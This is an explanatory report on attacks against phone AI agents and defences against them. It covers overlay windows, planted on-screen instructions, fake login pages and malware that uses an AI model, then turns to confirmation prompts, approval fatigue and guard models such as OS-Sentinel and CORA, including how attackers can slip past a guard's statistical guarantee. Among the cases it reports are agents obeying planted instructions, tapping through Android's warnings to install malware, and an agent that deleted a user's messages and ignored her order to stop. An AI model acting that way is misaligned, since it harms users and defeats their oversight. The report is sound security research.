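An agent can't simply discard all text that isn't drawn on the screen, because some of it is there for good reason. Android asks developers to give unlabelled icons a spoken description, which both blind users and agents depend on. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, recording which app each piece of text came from and whether the user could see it. The agent could then read hidden text without following instructions in it.

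### Taps that land in the wrong place

A malicious app can make an agent press the wrong button even when the agent has understood the screen correctly. The model takes a few seconds to choose an action, and the tap goes to whichever window is on top at that moment. If the malicious app has opened a window in the meantime, or has covered the intended button with a transparent window, the agent may press the attacker's button instead.

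*From Assistants to Adversaries* says in its introduction that transparent windows and pop-ups worked against every agent tested, but its detailed results show that each attack worked against seven of the nine. One of the four commercial agents resisted both. When an attack worked against an agent, it worked in all ten attempts.

The commercial agents did better against text on the screen. Three of the four always ignored planted instructions, while the fourth followed them in eight of ten attempts when it worked from screenshots. The researchers think that products from phone makers rely more on fixed rules and less on a language model, which protected them from planted instructions but made them less able to adapt. When another app's window changed the list of screen elements, three of the commercial agents failed every time, usually by getting stuck.

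A malicious app could also intercept links opened by all four commercial agents. For example, to start a route in the Chinese map app Amap, an agent may open a link that contains the start and the destination. A malicious app can register for the same kind of link and receive both addresses, which could be the user's home and workplace. The agents also opened impostor apps that used a real app's internal name, but the researchers had first replaced the real app for that test. The attack would rarely work on a phone that already has the real app, such as WeChat, installed.

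Fake login screens are more dangerous because an agent may already hold the password. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the user told the agent to log in to WeChat, and the malicious app covered WeChat with a copy of its login page. All five agents tried to enter the credentials on the fake page in all 20 attempts. A person might be suspicious of a login page in an app they had used an hour earlier.

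This attack is a weaker case of the confused deputy than it looks, because the malicious app used an accessibility service to detect that WeChat had opened. An app with that permission can already read much of what appears on the screen. Zhang and colleagues show separately that it can also record whatever any of the five agents types.

### Leaks between the agent and the phone

The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study run on a computer and use a debugging connection, which other apps on the phone can exploit.

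Four of the agents save each screenshot to shared storage before copying it to the computer. Another app with access to that storage can alter the screenshot before it is copied, which worked in 19 or 20 of 20 attempts against each agent. MobA avoids this problem by sending the screenshot straight to the computer. Three agents send some or all of the text they type in a system-wide broadcast, which any app can receive without a permission. Open-AutoGLM broadcasts all of its text, while MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 broadcast only characters outside the basic Latin set, such as those in Chinese names. AppAgent and AppAgentX do not broadcast the text they type.

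A more serious fault lets an attack spread from the phone to the computer. Four agents insert the model's text into a command without checking whether the computer will run part of it as a separate command. Only Open-AutoGLM encodes the text first. In a demonstration against AppAgent, the user asked the agent to send a WeChat message, and a malicious app ran its own command on the user's computer, even though the app could only draw over other apps and use shared storage. The command was harmless, but a real attacker could have installed software.

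Each of these three faults is avoided by the design of at least one of the five agents, so using a language model doesn't make them inevitable. They also shouldn't affect Gemini, which operates apps through Android's own framework. Its virtual display should keep out many of the windows that other apps draw on the visible screen, but none of these researchers tested it.

### How vendors responded

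*From Assistants to Adversaries* reports that two phone makers acknowledged the findings and thanked the researchers, but it mentions no fixes. Zhang and colleagues had more trouble reporting theirs. They contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but the open-source projects didn't clearly fall within those companies' security programmes. The projects' pages also offered no private channel for reporting faults, so they sent their reports to public contacts and outside reporting services instead. By January 2026, the projects had more than 37,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

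Some fixes seem fairly simple. *From Assistants to Adversaries* changed Mobile-Agent-v2 so that it rechecked the screen immediately before each action and matched the action to a real element. Attacks using transparent windows and pop-ups, which had worked every time, stopped working. Planted on-screen text still succeeded in two of ten attempts, down from ten. Rechecking the screen can reveal that a window has moved, but it doesn't show the agent which text to trust.

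### RatHat: malware with its own model

Criminals can also use an AI model to operate a victim's phone, even if the victim doesn't use an AI agent. The security company Zimperium published its analysis of one such program, RatHat, on 16 September 2026. According to the summary on Zimperium's *Threat Intelligence* page, RatHat steals banking PINs and one-time codes and reinstalls itself.

The RatHat malware reads the screen through an accessibility service, much as a phone agent might. *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* (Poireault, 2026) explains that it sends the accessibility tree to a popular AI assistant with a question in Mandarin, such as where a certain button is. The assistant replies with coordinates or an instruction to scroll, and the malware acts on the reply. Zimperium's report doesn't name the assistant, but one of its diagrams suggests it is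 Gemini. Other parts of the program steal the data, so the questions are harmless in themselves and little in them would lead the model to refuse.

Banking malware could press buttons in apps long before it could use an AI model. American Banker's *New Android banking trojan RatOn threatens U.S. banks* describes a program that makes automated transfers and targets one Czech bank. A fixed script has to match the app it attacks, so an update or a change of language can break it. A model can look for the transfer button in a layout the attacker has never seen, which probably makes it easier to attack many banks at once.

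An earlier program, PromptSpy, used Gemini in this way, mainly to lock itself into the list of recent apps. TechNadu's *PromptSpy* notes that the model's directions help the program handle different Android versions and phone makers' designs. Zimperium also lists ArcticRAT, which uses xAI's Grok to search stolen text messages for login codes and account balances.

The model makes RatHat more flexible but gives it no additional rights. Malware was already widely abusing the accessibility service when Xu, Yao and colleagues studied it in *DVa* (2024). RatHat gets its deepest control, including the power to remove security apps, from Android's wireless debugging. Group-IB, another security company, describes the same technique in a program called RedHook. The News International's headline, *New Android malware uses AI to take over your phone* (2026), therefore overstates the AI's role.

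Zimperium sells protection against mobile malware, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion from RatHat that traditional security tools are insufficient. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) describes similar abilities, but Arntz writes for Malwarebytes, which also sells such protection. The technical description of RatHat is still detailed enough to take seriously. It is unclear how many people RatHat has harmed, and Poireault's account of the analysis gives no number of victims.

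### How likely these attacks are

The success rates in these studies apply to a phone that already has the malicious app, with any permissions it needs, while a vulnerable agent is running. We can therefore infer little about the average owner's risk from a result of 20 out of 20. If, hypothetically, one person in 1,000 installed such an app and one in ten of those used a vulnerable agent, an attack that never failed would reach one person in 10,000.

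Attackers are well practised at persuading people to install malware. RatHat's distributors use text messages and advertisements that lead to fake download pages for streaming apps or browsers such as Chrome. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, analysed malware that posed as Booking.com, and Zimperium (2026) describes malware disguised as an update to the Google Play Store. Zimperium tracked 34 active families of banking malware in 2025 (*Mobile Banking Heist*, 2026).

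People who install apps only from an official store face less risk, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but they aren't completely safe. ThaiCERT's *Android Malware Uses AI to Generate Ad Clicks* (2026) reports that apps in Xiaomi's own app store were harmless at first and received malicious code in later updates. An app that attacks only agents might be especially hard to spot, since malware scanners missed the ones that Wu, Peng and colleagues built.

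The agent might even install the malicious app itself. *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents in more than 2,000 trials, some with attacks and some without. Fraudulent advertisements, which require no malicious app on the phone, succeeded more than 80% of the time. The more advanced agents, which can work across several apps, consistently installed malware, even when this meant getting past Android's warnings. In these cases the agent is a confused deputy, because an attacker tricks it into using the user's power to approve an installation. Promptfoo's database of AI vulnerabilities lists the agents as Mobile-Agent-E, AppAgent, AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT, M3A, T3A, SeeAct and MobA, with models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini. Current models may be more careful.

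For now, an ordinary phone owner is probably more likely to encounter conventional banking malware than an app designed to deceive an agent. Researchers carried out the attacks on agents described here as tests, mostly on tools that few people outside research use, whereas criminals are already distributing RatHat. An attacker who has persuaded someone to turn on an accessibility service also has little need for that person's agent.

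Attacks that need only the overlay permission, or no permission at all, are more likely to become a problem as phone agents spread, because denying a suspicious app access to messages protects a user much less when a vulnerable agent is on the same phone.

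## Asking the user to confirm, take over or supervise

Many of the mistakes and attacks described so far end with one decisive tap on a button such as "Send" or "Place order". If the agent pauses before that tap, the user can still prevent the harm, even when the agent has misread the screen or followed a stranger's instructions. This works only if the agent does pause and the user notices what is wrong.

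### Five ways to involve the user

An agent can show the user a plan before it acts, so that the user can correct any misunderstanding. For a food order, the plan might list the app, the dishes and the delivery address. But a plan can't cover what the agent hasn't seen yet, such as a sold-out dish or a message planted by an attacker.

Confirmations and takeovers happen when the agent reaches a specific step. In a takeover, the user can enter a password or card number themselves, so the agent never needs to know it. Live viewing lets the user watch the agent's screen and press a stop button. It doesn't interrupt the user, but it helps only if they are looking at the right moment. With standing permission, the user decides once for a whole feature, app or type of action, and the agent then stops asking.

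In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to ask for permission very often or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users had little ability to inspect or control. In ChatGPT's chat mode, users had to approve each action that needed permission and could not do so in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. None of the five was a phone agent, but phone agents face the same choice between asking users often and leaving decisions to an AI reviewer.

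### What Gemini asks about

Gemini's screen automation uses all five designs. It may show a plan, which the user can correct by typing a reply. Gemini then works in the background, even if the user closes the chat. Tapping "View progress" opens a live view, where the user can take control, and a "Stop task" button ends the run. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, a notification that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works. The user sets the standing permission for screen automation to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". Google has also announced switches for individual apps and a record of the apps an assistant used in the past 24 hours.

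Google gives examples of what triggers a takeover or a confirmation on the phone. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* has a similar list for the web browser:

| | Gemini in Android apps | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes over | Entering passwords or payment details, finalising transactions, signing in, creating an account | Finalising financial transactions, accepting terms of service, creating an account |
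| The user confirms | Sending communications, such as a message to a driver; changing details, such as a delivery address | Sending communications, modifying data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |

The Chrome list includes opening a sensitive site, a step that only reveals information. The phone list includes no such step, although an agent can expose a private conversation just by opening a chat.

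Google doesn't promise these pauses, saying only that Gemini "may" ask the user to take over and "aims to" ask for confirmation. Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who had instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A pause is more dependable when a separate program enforces it, and automatic checks can also determine when the agent needs to ask.

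Google holds the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes, not only for unexpected purchases. Its help page says, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task". This is partly reasonable, since the user chooses the task and can stop it at any time. But Google also calls monitoring the most important protection, while the feature's main attraction is that Gemini works while the user does something else. Monitoring may even be impossible in Gemini Agent, a separate feature that carries out multi-step tasks and can run them on a schedule. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action. A help page also doesn't settle who is legally liable for a loss, and liability is one of the banks' worries about agents.

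### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent is about to act. The action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action costs the user *L*. Without a question, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A question costs the user *c* in time and annoyance. If the user notices a wrong action with probability *d* and stops it, the expected loss that remains is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The agent should therefore ask when

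*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

This is a simple case of the expected-utility reasoning that *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) credits to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz.

If the error rate is 2%, the user is fully attentive (*d* = 1) and an interruption costs $0.50, asking is worthwhile only when an error would lose more than $25. Asking about a $60 order saves $1.20 on average, so it is worth the interruption, but asking about a $2 slip, such as an unwanted extra sauce, saves only $0.04.

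The rule requires a numerical value for every loss, which is hard to set for a leaked secret or an insulted friend. It also leaves out the chance that the user wrongly rejects a good action. Its biggest weakness in practice is the assumption that *d* is close to 1.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar questions tend to start approving them without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks while an agent asked permission to run commands. During each session, one of the prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

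With the same 2% error rate and $0.50 interruption, these figures change the result of the rule:

| Chance that the user notices | Saving from a question about a $60 order | Smallest loss worth a question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.20 | $25 |
| 17% | $0.20 | $147 |
| 13.6% | $0.16 | $184 |
| 5% | $0.06 | $500 |

The $60 order is as risky as before, but asking the user now prevents too little of the expected loss to be worth the interruption. Asking is still worthwhile for a $2,000 bank transfer, because even at *d* = 5% it prevents $2 of the $40 expected loss. That leaves $38, so a large transfer also needs some other protection.

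Trivial questions also make important ones less effective. If fifty trivial questions lower the user's chance of noticing a problem from 17% to 5%, a question about that transfer saves $2.00 instead of $6.80. An agent that asks about everything can therefore be less safe than one that asks less often, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. People may also be better at checking dinner orders, since a restaurant's name is easier to judge than a programming command. Still, Anthropic's usage data suggest that the problem also occurs outside experiments. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the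 agent shows them, perhaps because plans are easier to judge and appear less often. And 62% of users have at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These numbers don't measure the risk of using automatic approval, because people don't file reports when it goes well.

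### What people notice

Users may also miss problems even when they aren't tired of answering questions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do on computers, rather than phones, with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one travel task, the agent inflated the price of one company's ticket to steer the user towards a competitor. Each participant completed three of the nine tasks, and the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

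With only a general notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something or were unsure. This rose to 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every answer, but only to 25.0% with the strongest warning, an alert that interrupted the user at suspicious output. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact effect of each warning is uncertain. Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous, but only 7.3% noticed the attack in it.

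People can also feel sure of work they have checked badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks, and many were highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that helped people check an agent's work faster but also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Making a confirmation screen quicker and more reassuring may therefore not make it safer.

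Live supervision has had better results against manipulative web pages. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. However, they focused on the agent's chosen path and overlooked the rest of the page. Watching an agent fail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Participants in *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) were as willing to delegate tasks after watching agents under attack as before, possibly because they hadn't recognised the attacks.

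### Where people want to be asked

Most people seem to want an agent to do the work but leave them some control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the agent to carry out much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional matters.

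A single check at the end gives users the final say, but it may come too late to save them time. Seven of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study disliked it because an early error could ruin everything that followed. The researchers then built a model that places checks along the way to minimise the total time needed to get a correct result. In a test with 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model assumes the user can go back and redo a faulty step, which is true of a wrong search filter but not of a sent message. The check has to come before any irreversible action, even if this takes longer.

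Users often don't know what they want to be asked until the choice comes up. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who hadn't specified a brand of toothpaste and stepped in only when they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025) proposes that a phone agent ordering shoes should ask about the brand when it reaches that option rather than at the start.

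Standing rules could reduce the number of questions, but Yan's study found that people rarely use them to decide actions in advance. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond those goals. One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

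The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to the user later. It also stopped the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the third group. The table gives the share of prompts for each such action that users approved:

| Unrequested action | Asked every time | AI model reviewed first | User set rules first |
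|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the difference in the table comes from who saw the prompts. In the third group, people with a "never" rule didn't get a prompt, which left the more permissive users to answer. That can't explain the whole difference, because the group's overall blocking rate includes the "never" rules and was still the lowest. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to this group, so the groups weren't fully random. No real money or data was at stake, and some approvals may have been sensible, since many people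 would be glad to have an assistant check their flight.

### What a good confirmation shows

A confirmation prompt such as "Send report.csv to the auditor?" can look harmless even when the file contains data the user wanted to keep private. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used this case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to test what a confirmation should show. The user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals, but a planted instruction made it copy the full invoice rows into the file. The tool, recipient and file name were all acceptable, so only someone who knew how the agent had made the file could see the violation.

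Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. They saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
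| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quoted the user's original restriction and stated in one place what the action would do, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. It didn't include a judgement on whether this was a violation. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts led to a further reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this effect may not be real.

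Even with the short description, people rejected 45% of bad requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, but the frequency of bad requests probably matters too. People who see a bad request in every second prompt have more reason to stay alert than people whose agent is right 98% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues recommend that a confirmation repeat the user's own restriction, show the exact action and its combined effect, and let the user check the evidence. On a phone, a confirmation for a message should identify the recipient by more than a first name, so that the user can distinguish between two contacts named Anna. It should also show the text and the source app of any private data. A confirmation for an order should show the merchant, the delivery address and the total including fees.

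The agent shouldn't write the confirmation screen, because it may be mistaken or under an attacker's control. In the SafeBreach case, a planted notification could make Gemini announce messages that nobody had sent, and a manipulated agent could also misdescribe a payment. The details on the screen should come from software that records the actual recipient, amount and data. If any of them changes after the user approves, the system should ask again.

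The phone's operating system is best placed to display the confirmation, because it can prevent other apps from covering it and the agent from tapping it. Otherwise an agent might approve its own request, much as some research agents tapped through Android's warnings to install malware. A trusted recorder can still miss violations. The one Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so users would not have been warned about roughly one in nine.

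### Fingerprints and signed payments

A phone can require a fingerprint or face scan for payments. An agent that can only tap and type can't supply one, so it can't pay on its own. A successful scan shows that someone enrolled on the phone approved a request at that moment, but they may not have read the amount, since a tired user can scan a finger as automatically as they tap "OK".

Signed payment records can tie an approval to a particular purchase. Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. Its main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a purchase works when the user is present:

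1. The agent assembles the order, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists it.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the signed checkout, which no longer matches if anyone alters the order.
3. A "Trusted Surface" shows the details to the user and obtains their approval. A language model must not run this screen.
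4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the hash before they complete the sale.

A user who will be away signs limits in advance, such as spending no more than $60 on dinner tonight. The agent later signs the final order with its own key, and the other parties check that the order stays within the limits. AP2 recommends that this permission expire as soon as the task allows.

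If everyone implements the protocol correctly, the mandates prove that an authorised key approved a particular order and that nobody changed it afterwards. They don't prove that the user wasn't deceived, so an overview of the protocol claims too much when it says that the user's signature on a cart gives "non-repudiable proof of their intent". For example, a planted review could lead the agent to choose a more expensive restaurant, and the user could validly sign the order without knowing why the agent chose it. When the user is away, a $60 limit doesn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong dinner for $58.

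*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) raised this objection to the first version of AP2, and Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found that it still applied to version 0.2. The signatures don't protect the product listings, search results and messages between agents that shape an order before anyone signs it. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats, rate eight as high-risk in at least one kind of set-up, and demonstrate attacks that cover all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so their results show that the attacks are possible but not whether any have affected customers.

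AP2 also needs merchants and payment companies to take part, whereas Gemini's screen automation works without their cooperation. In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts would help show what each party approved. But if a user's agent was deceived, these records could make the charge harder to contest, because they would show a valid approval for exactly what the merchant delivered.

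## Automatic checks before an action is carried out

Users can't confirm every tap an agent makes, so researchers have built guards, which are separate programs or models that check each action the agent proposes. If the guard approves the action, the phone carries it out without interrupting the user. If the guard flags the action, it can block it, send the agent back to try something else, or prompt the user to decide. With a good guard, users would have to confirm only the doubtful actions.

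### What a guard can check

The simplest guards apply fixed rules, such as forbidding changes to system files or raising an alarm when a card number appears on the screen. Rules are fast and predictable, but they ignore context. They would treat a bank balance on the screen the same way whether the user asked to see it or asked for a pizza, though only the second case is a warning sign.

A guard model that reads the screen can take context into account, but it also reads anything an attacker has planted there, so an attack that misleads the agent can mislead the guard too. Yu and colleagues describe a test in which a post told the agent to buy 100 Nvidia shares. When the agent went to open a stock-trading app, a guard running on the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL approved the step as safe.

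Other guards compare each action with the user's task. *VeriSafe Agent* (2025) does this with logical rules. For a dinner order, such rules might require the right restaurant, dish and address before the agent may tap "Place order". If a condition fails, the guard tells the agent which one, and this feedback raised the agent's task completion rate by 130%. Yu and colleagues object that strict logic works poorly for vague requests. The guard in *OSGuard*, built for desktop computers, instead uses a model to classify each action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the agent has to propose a different one from the same screen.

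### OS-Sentinel

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Sentinel*, combined fixed rules with a model's judgement. Their guard works as follows:

1. A rule-based verifier calculates a hash from the size, owner and modification time of system files, and compares it before and after each step. If the hash has changed, the verifier flags the step.
2. The verifier also searches the screen's text for sensitive terms, such as "recovery phrase", and for patterns such as card numbers. Each match adds to a risk score, and the verifier flags the step if the score passes a fixed limit.
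3. A model-based judge looks at the screen and the action, and decides whether the action is risky in context.
4. In strict mode, the guard raises an alarm if either part objects. In consensus mode, both must object. The researchers used strict mode for their main results.

Some of these checks come too late to prevent harm. A file's hash changes only after the agent has changed the file, and the judge's instructions for single steps include the screen that appears after the action. OS-Sentinel therefore might not stop an agent from deleting a folder, though it could stop the agent before it deletes another.

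#### The MobileRisk dataset

To test the guard, Sun and colleagues built MobileRisk, a set of 204 recorded trajectories, half of them safe and half unsafe. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out the tasks, and people then completed or corrected the recordings and marked the first unsafe step. Of the 102 safe runs, 51 are corrected versions of unsafe ones, which should expose a guard that objects to anything involving money or passwords. The unsafe runs fall into ten categories:

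| Category | Share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Over-automation (sensitive tasks without the user's approval) | 18.6% |
| Privacy violations | 17.6% |
| Legal and compliance problems | 14.7% |
| Destructive actions | 12.7% |
| Malicious use | 9.8% |
| Harmful content | 5.9% |
| Prompt injection | 5.9% |
| Resource abuse | 5.9% |
| Interference with the interface | 4.9% |
| Evading security mechanisms | 3.9% |

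Only about six runs involve prompt injection, so MobileRisk says little about how well a guard resists strangers' instructions.

#### The gain over each part alone

OS-Sentinel was most accurate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its judge, classifying 71.7% of the runs correctly, compared with 60.2% for the same model alone and 54.5% for a set of rules adapted from MobileSafetyBench. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy was 60.8% with or without the rules.

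The paper also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe runs that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. OS-Sentinel scored higher than the model alone for all six models tested, with 73.0% against 57.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But half of the runs in MobileRisk are unsafe, so a guard that raised an alarm every time would score 66.7%, which is more than OS-Sentinel scored with four of the six models.

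Yu and colleagues later ran OS-Sentinel with the newer Qwen3-VL. The numbers of alarms follow from the precision and recall they published:

| Guard | Unsafe runs caught (of 102) | Safe runs flagged (of 102) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 58 | 42 | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-VL alone | 65 | 28 | 68.1% |
| OS-Sentinel (both) | 83 | 54 | 64.2% |

Adding the rules caught 18 more unsafe runs but also caused 26 more false alarms. In one typical false alarm, the user asked the agent to clear an app's cache, and the verifier flagged the file changes as destructive. Sun and colleagues accept such errors because a false alarm only causes a pause, while a missed danger can cause permanent loss. This reasoning holds for a single alarm, but a guard that interrupts half of all harmless tasks would add to approval fatigue.

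OS-Sentinel was also poor at finding the moment when a run became unsafe. Its best version scored 31.4 out of 100 on the paper's measure of this. A guard that never raised an alarm would score 50, because the measure gives full marks for a safe run without an alarm.

The MobileRisk dataset may be part of the problem. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *MobileGrail* that it marks the step where a risk first appears, which can come long before any harm. In a storage clean-up, the marked step only displays a list of files, and the agent confirms the deletion 21 steps later. A guard trained on such labels would block many harmless steps.

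### How CORA decides whether to act

OS-Sentinel's rules use a fixed limit chosen by hand. *CORA* describes a guard that instead sets its limit from labelled examples and a target for how much harm is acceptable. The guard uses two models, both based on AutoGLM, a phone model with nine billion parameters.

The "Guardian" receives the user's request, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 1,588 labelled steps and weighted errors on harmful steps three times as heavily as errors on safe ones. Because the score depends on the action as well as the screen, "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" can get different scores on the same page.

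If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone carries out the action. If it is higher, a "Diagnostician" model explains the problem and then aborts the task, prompts the user to confirm, or has the agent reconsider. Both models treat the user's original request as fixed and all text on the screen only as evidence. At a threshold of 0.7, harmful actions made up 1.30% of all steps with this separation and 5.58% without it.

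### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

CORA sets its threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The developer collects *n* labelled examples and measures the average loss *R* that the guard would have allowed at each possible threshold. For a guard, the loss is usually 1 if a harmful action goes ahead and 0 otherwise. The method then picks the most permissive threshold for which

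*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ target

where *B* is the largest possible loss in a single case.

With 199 labelled steps, *B* = 1 and a target of 5%, *R* = *k*/199 if *k* harmful steps would go ahead, and the left side simplifies to (*k* + 1)/200. Nine harmful steps give exactly 5%, which is allowed, but ten give 5.5%. The developer can therefore sort the steps by risk score and raise the threshold until just before the tenth harmful step would go ahead.

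The extra 1 in *k* + 1 stands for the next step, which hasn't been seen yet. The method assumes the worst case, that this step is harmful and gets through. If the average loss over all 200 steps is still within 5%, and the new step is equally likely to be any of the 200, then its expected loss is at most 5%. With only 18 examples, the guard would have to block everything, because even with no errors among them the average would be 1/19, or 5.3%.

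The method also requires that the loss never increase as the guard becomes stricter. This holds here because lowering the threshold can only block more actions. CORA uses the same formula with *B* = 1.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than it may sound. *CORA* says that a 1% target keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out by itself, but the formula limits them to 1% of all proposed steps, including blocked ones. If the guard blocked half of the steps, up to 2% of the actions the agent carried out could be harmful. The limit also applies to steps, not tasks, so a 5% target permits an average of one harmful action per 20-step task. If only 3% of an agent's proposed steps are harmful, a guard that approves everything meets a 5% target.

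### Why the guarantee fails under attack

The argument above depends on the new step being equally likely to be any of the 200. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines it as a joint distribution that stays the same however the cases are reordered. This means that new steps must look like further random draws from the pile that the developer labelled.

An attacker has every reason to make new cases look different from the old ones. Suppose the developer has set the threshold correctly for the old cases, and an attacker then finds a wording that the Guardian always scores as harmless, such as a polite request in an invoice. If the attacker sends it so widely that one step in ten is a harmful action of this kind, the harm rate is at least 10%, twice the target, because the developer's calculation doesn't cover the new cases.

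Ordinary changes can break the exchangeability assumption too, for example when an app gets a new layout or a user switches to another language. CORA can partly correct for this by giving more weight to labelled examples from the apps that people actually use. This helps if banking steps are more common in real use than in the sample, but not if the sample has no examples of a particular kind of attack. *CORA* doesn't claim that its full guarantee holds after such changes, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) names exchangeability as a main limitation of the method in general.

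A developer can add each newly discovered attack to the sample and recalculate the threshold. Until then, the guard's statistical guarantee does not cover that attack, although the guard may still detect it.

### CORA's results

*CORA* comes with its own benchmark, Phone-Harm, which has 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps and divide equally into misuse by the user, prompt injection, and mistakes by the agent. Labellers judged each step only from what was visible at that moment, as a guard would have to. The table shows the results on the harmful tasks:

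| Set-up | Harmful actions carried out (share of all steps) | Steps carried out | Score for choosing the right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM without a guard | 3.58% | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| With a safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| With keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| With a model as critic | 4.30% | 46.5% | 44.2% |
| With CORA | 4.37% | 79.8% | 85.3% |

The harm rate was slightly higher with CORA than without a guard, and the unguarded agent was already below 5%, the target in the paper's tests of CORA's components. CORA's clearest advantage is in the last column, which measures whether the system aborted misuse, asked the user about injections and made the agent reconsider its mistakes. But CORA's designers chose these three responses and trained their model to give them, while the other set-ups were not built to do so.

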